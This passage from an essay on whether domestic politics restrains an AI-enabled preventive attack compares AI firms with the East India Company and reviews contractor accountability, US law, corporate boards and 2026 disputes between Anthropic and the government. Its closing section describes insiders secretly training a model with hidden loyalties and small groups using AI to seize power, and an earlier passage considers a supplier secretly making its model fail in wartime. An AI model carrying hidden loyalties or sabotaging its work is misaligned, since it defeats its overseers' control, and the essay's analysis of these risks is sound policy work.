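With 63 insiders the chance of exposure reaches 47%, just enough to deter the leader in the example. Real insiders don't decide independently, because they influence one another and their superiors pick them partly for discretion, but having more of them still makes exposure more likely. Secret operations have needed a lot of people, and AI could do much of the work of finding targets, writing software and planning attacks. If only 20 people had to know, the chance of exposure would fall to 18%.

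## Chartered companies, AI firms and a company-held AI lead

The most capable AI systems belong to companies, so a company could hold an AI lead before any government does. Companies have made war before. From the seventeenth century onwards, European governments gave some trading companies charters to wage war, make peace and rule. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) calls them company-states and argues that they, rather than sovereign states, drove European expansion. Norgaard's review of the book links the creation of company-states to the growing military competition among European powers in the early seventeenth century.

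### The English East India Company

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A 1661 charter also let it send warships and soldiers to its trading posts, and make peace or war with non-Christian rulers where it traded. The Company remained a business throughout, and its shareholders elected its directors in London. *Outsourcing Empire*, in the Asian Review of Books, notes that this publicly traded company was India's colonial overlord until just before the American Civil War.

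A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so an officer who asked for permission to fight would wait about a year for the answer. The directors often disliked wars because they were expensive, but officers in India could get rich from them. In 1757 Robert Clive conspired with a general of the nawab of Bengal, defeated the nawab at Plassey and put the general on the throne. The directors had not ordered this and learned of it months later. Clive received about £234,000 in gifts from the new ruler, and the Company kept the power it had gained.

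Even the Company's senior officials in India had trouble stopping wars. An act of 1773 required its governments in Bombay and Madras to get Calcutta's consent before starting one, except in an emergency. Two years later Bombay went to war without that consent, in support of a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy. Calcutta condemned the war and negotiated a treaty to end it, but the fighting resumed and lasted until 1782.

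### Parliament's attempt to stop the wars

The India Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It forbade the governor-general to start a war, or to sign a treaty that would require one, without express orders from London. He could act without orders only if an enemy had attacked the British or their Indian allies, or was actually preparing to. This rule is close to Levy's distinction between preemptive and preventive war, since a ruler's growing strength alone did not justify fighting without London's approval.

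The act also created a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the Company's political and military affairs. The new rules had an effect for some years. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, went to war with Tipu Sultan of Mysore in 1790 only after Tipu had attacked one of the Company's allies. But Cornwallis had got around the ban on new alliances by writing the ruler of Hyderabad a letter that he said was as binding as a treaty. In 1795 his successor, John Shore, stayed neutral when the Marathas attacked Hyderabad, partly because he thought the act required it.

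Richard Wellesley, who took over in 1798, was much keener on war. Tipu had asked France for help and received about a hundred volunteers from Mauritius. Napoleon then landed in Egypt, which made a French threat to India more credible. Wellesley treated Tipu's dealings with France as preparation for an attack and invaded Mysore in 1799. The war looks largely preventive, but the exception in the act gave him an argument for it. Ministers in London, who were at war with France, approved of the invasion, and Wellesley received a higher title.

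Wellesley went to war with the Marathas in 1803, and this time the expense alarmed the directors. Cornwallis returned to replace him in 1805 with instructions to make peace, but by then the Company had taken Delhi. Wellesley's critics in the House of Commons failed to get him condemned, and he became foreign secretary in 1809. Parliament's ban therefore restrained governors who were inclined to obey it, for about fourteen years, but did not stop one who wanted to fight and could expect to be forgiven in London if he won.

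### Do voters notice when contractors die?

Most of the Company's soldiers were Indians, whose deaths had little effect on British politics. Modern governments also use contractors alongside their own soldiers. By 2008 the United States had about 190,000 contractors in Iraq, more than it had troops. In *Private Security and Democracy*, Avant and Sigelman (2010) compared the use of contractors with the use of troops to see whether hiring contractors weakens constitutional checks and other features that are supposed to make democracies cautious.

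Deborah Avant described some of this research in "The Mercenary Debate" (*The American Interest*, 2009). In an experiment, many participants felt as much anger or sadness about the deaths of private security contractors as about the deaths of soldiers. They thought the contractors worked mainly for money, but tended to assume that anyone who volunteered for an unpopular war must need the money badly.

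However, voters can't react to deaths they never hear about. From the start of the Iraq war to early 2007, *The New York Times* ran 47 articles mentioning American soldiers for every one that mentioned private security forces. The Pentagon did not count contractors' deaths, and researchers knew of more than 1,200 only because of insurance claims. *Dead Contractors* (Schooner and Swan, 2012) found that contractors were dying at rates similar to soldiers' and sometimes higher, mostly without the public noticing. It also quotes the scholar Jon Michaels, who thinks Americans do care less about contractors, but Avant's experiment suggests that the bigger problem is that people don't know about the deaths.

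Contractors may even attract more blame. Johnson, Geva and Meier (2019), in *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?*, asked people about a failed mission by either soldiers or a private company to protect an American diplomat. Using a company seemed to lower people's opinion of the performance and perhaps increased blame. Ramirez and Wood (2019), in *Public Attitudes toward Private Military Companies*, found less support for using contractors, especially in combat, among people who thought such companies cared mainly about profit and were unaccountable.

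Contractors seem to reduce the chance of exposure but not the penalty for it. That should worry anyone who relies on voters to restrain an attack with AI, because such an attack might kill no Americans, leaving no coffins or insurance claims to reveal who took part.

### How far the comparison holds

The East India Company had a charter to make war, its own army, and tax revenue from millions of people. An AI company has none of these, and it depends on chips that American allies help to make. Police can also arrest its leaders, and a president can send them an order in seconds, whereas orders from the East India Company's directors in London took six months to reach Calcutta.

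Distance let officers finish a war, or at least get well into one, before London could object. Speed could have the same effect. If a cyberattack lasts six hours, a government that learns of it the next morning is in much the same position as the directors after Plassey, able to punish the people responsible or keep what they have won.

The American government also relies on companies for a capability it lacks, as European rulers once did. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Patell and Guest. Rival states may assume that the government's links with these companies are closer than they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the result as a sign of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest quote. China might therefore retaliate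 against the United States for an attack that an American company had made without the government's permission.

### Laws against private attacks

A company that attacked a foreign rival by itself would almost certainly be committing a crime. The Neutrality Act of 1794 forbids anyone in the United States to organise, pay for or join a military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. In 1854 a San Francisco jury took eight minutes to acquit William Walker, who had tried to conquer part of Mexico, and he soon made himself president of Nicaragua. Prosecutors still use the law occasionally. In 2016 a federal court sentenced four men who had helped with a failed coup in the Gambia, and the longest sentence was a year and a day.

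Congress wrote that law with ships and soldiers in mind, so a court might not count a cyberattack as a military expedition. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 fits better because it forbids breaking into or damaging computers without authorisation, including many abroad. A first offence of intentional damage can bring ten years in prison, and a company has no legal defence in having been hacked first. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 to allow limited hacking back did not pass.

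But the 1986 act exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence and law enforcement agencies. A company acting for an intelligence agency could therefore legally carry out an intrusion that might be a crime if it acted alone. A president can also pardon people who commit federal crimes. A pardon would not protect them from state prosecutors, and California, where several leading AI companies are based, has its own law against computer intrusion.

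The U.S. Constitution lets Congress authorize private attacks by issuing letters of marque, which once licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels. Congress has not used this power since the War of 1812, and using it now would require a public vote. A company that wanted legal protection for a secret attack would therefore have a better chance of getting it from an intelligence agency.

### Boards, investors and staff

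A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, which in principle is a quicker remedy than an election. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 because it no longer trusted him to be candid with it. He was back as chief executive within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

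Directors who objected to a serious crime, such as an attack, would be in a stronger position than the directors in that dispute. OpenAI also reorganised in 2025 and accepted terms from Delaware's attorney general that require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. But directors can only act on what managers tell them or what they find out for themselves. A board that meets every few weeks, like a legislature in recess, would probably not convene in time to stop an attack that lasts six hours.

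Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Choosing directors gives the trust influence over who runs the company, but not a vote on particular operations.

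Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may not knowingly break the law to make money. A Delaware judge wrote in 2011 that the state's law "does not charter law breakers", whereas the East India Company's 1661 charter allowed it to make war. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly break the law, but they might not want to. An attack that set back a competitor by a year could make their shares more valuable, and they might not object until it led to sanctions or a prosecution.

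Staff have sometimes stopped their company's military work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of close cooperation between the military and four AI companies, including Google. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to get the records.

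Google's employees had months to organise and knew what they were objecting to. If a few executives planned an attack, most employees would have neither that time nor that knowledge. Companies also need their engineers less as AI does more of the engineering, so threats to resign may have less effect than they did in 2018 or 2023.

### The order that withdrew two models

The American government can act against an AI company much faster than a board can. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at that scale, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations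 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, the rules it had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal affairs site Lawfare noted that the department had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, also had to exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement. Both models were available again on 1 July.

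On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order to Anthropic amounted to the mandatory licensing that the June executive order on AI had ruled out. Conner, writing in October, also describes the result as licensing in practice.

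An AI company is therefore nothing like the East India Company in its relations with its own government. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best products off the market for nineteen days without a vote in Congress or a prior court ruling. But the order controlled who could use the models, and Anthropic's American employees could keep using them inside the company. That access would have been enough for people planning an attack. To stop them, the government would have had to learn of the plan and then send the police or cut the power.

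### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had already been fighting the government for months over military use. Its contracts allowed national security work but prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the phrase. Anthropic refused two days later. This account comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

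President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, the first time it had applied that designation to an American company. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

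The results so far are mixed:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Suspends one designation |
| April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Strikes down the first designation as unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other by two votes to one |

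In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In Washington, the majority held that the other law covers any risk that a supplier might manipulate a product to stop it working, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a company's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked.

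Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

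The Pentagon's technology chief said that by September the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Anthropic's refusal did the company a great deal of harm and inconvenienced the military for some months.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits covers preventive war. The Pentagon could have used Claude to plan a cyberattack on a rival's data centres without breaking either limit, as long as a human officer approved each step. Claude apparently had some role in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns about the raid with Palantir, a military contractor, but Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The Pentagon later cited the episode as a reason to doubt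 that Claude would keep working when the military needed it.

### Should companies refuse?

A company that refuses military work can be seen as another check on the government, like an officer who won't carry out an unlawful order. The refusal might come before the attack, and if it is public, voters and legislators learn that something is being planned. PTI's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) calls the limits Anthropic wanted partial protection for democracy, because they would keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. If machines can do everything soldiers do, soldiers can no longer stop an attack by refusing to take part, and the company that makes the machines may be the last private party that can refuse.

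But nobody elected Anthropic. Voters chose the president, who answers to them for how the armed forces fight, while Amodei answers to a board. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he announced that soldiers would not be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026)). A company with worse judgement could refuse to help defend an ally because it wanted to keep selling to the attacker.

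This objection is stronger against some refusals than others. A supplier that declines a contract leaves the government free to buy from someone else, and even the judge who suspended the designation in March did not require the Pentagon to employ Anthropic (Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). A supplier that secretly made its model fail during a war would be taking a military decision away from elected officials. Henderson's distinction between open limits and sabotage seems right, even if the majority was correct about the wording of the law.

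But open refusal restrains the government only when no other company can do the work, and in 2026 several could. A company with a real AI lead would have no equal competitor, so its refusal might prevent an attack. The company would then also have a private veto over national defence, which is what the critics fear. The president might try to use the law to take over the system. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents require companies to give priority to defence contracts, though lawyers disagree about whether presidents could use it to make a company retrain a model.

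### Which restraints survive

How much domestic politics restrains a preventive attack depends largely on whether the company attacks by itself, sells its system to a government that attacks, or has leaders who join officials in acting outside normal procedures.

| Restraint | Company acts alone | Government uses the company's system | Company leaders and officials act together in secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
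| Voters | Cannot remove the company's leaders, but can punish a government that protects them | Can punish the government if they find out | Can act only if they find out while elections still matter |
| Congress | Can investigate afterwards | Has the usual powers, but hears less about contractors than about troops | Does not know, unless somebody talks |
| Criminal law | Applies in full | Exempts much authorised work | Applies, but the people involved may influence prosecutors or get pardons |
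| Employees | Can refuse or report a crime | Can refuse, but the government can change supplier | Matter less if AI does the work |

A company acting alone would be breaking the law, and its own government would usually oppose it too, since China might retaliate against the whole country. But the company would bear only a small part of that retaliation. In the numerical example from the beginning, attacking was worth 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1 for the losses of fighting) and peace was worth 0.73. A company that expected the same gains but only a tenth of the losses would value the attack at 0.89, so a penalty would have to exceed 0.16 to deter it, instead of 0.07. If its leaders saw only a one in five chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8, which is most of the stake. The threat of prison might still deter an executive who is already rich.

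When the government uses a company's system, all the restraints on governments remain, but contractors add some new weaknesses to the existing ones. The War Powers Resolution applies to the armed forces, so an operation run by a company's engineers might never have to be reported to Congress. Avant pointed out that the government can use contractors without Congress authorising them or even hearing about them, and that when Congress limited their numbers in Colombia in 2001, the companies hired foreigners to get round the limit. Officials also often refuse requests to see contracts because they contain business secrets. Avant and de Nevers (2011) warn in *Military Contractors & the American Way of War* that governments can use such companies to pursue aims the public does not support.

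### Company leaders and officials together

The most dangerous arrangement is a small group that includes both people who control the AI and people who control parts of the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such people could use AI to seize power without the many helpers a coup has usually needed. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Insiders at a company might secretly train a model to be loyal to them and then sell it to the army. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

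Their subject is power at home, but the same methods would work for an attack abroad that most of the government had not approved. A hidden loyalty is particularly worrying because an army could carry out an attack that its own commanders had never ordered. The group might also start a war first to justify emergency powers. All of this requires AI that can do the work of officials and soldiers, which makes it more speculative than the other two cases.

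Officials and private businessmen have cooperated in this way without AI. In 1984 Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Oliver North, an officer on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, then supplied the Contras through a network of private companies with their own aircraft, run by Richard Secord, a retired general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman. They funded the operation with money Congress did not control, including profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

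In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the network's planes and captured a survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, who talked. Prosecutors charged fourteen people and won eleven convictions, but appeals courts overturned two, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of the people charged. The network had needed pilots, mechanics, bankers and an airstrip, whereas one that needed only computers would have had no crew member who could be captured and talk.

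Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, and to let outsiders test models for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group controls it alone. A legislature with a comparable system could at least check what the executive told it. But this sharing would have to happen before the group with the lead decided to act, and a company or president who expected the lead to last only a few months might be reluctant to share it.
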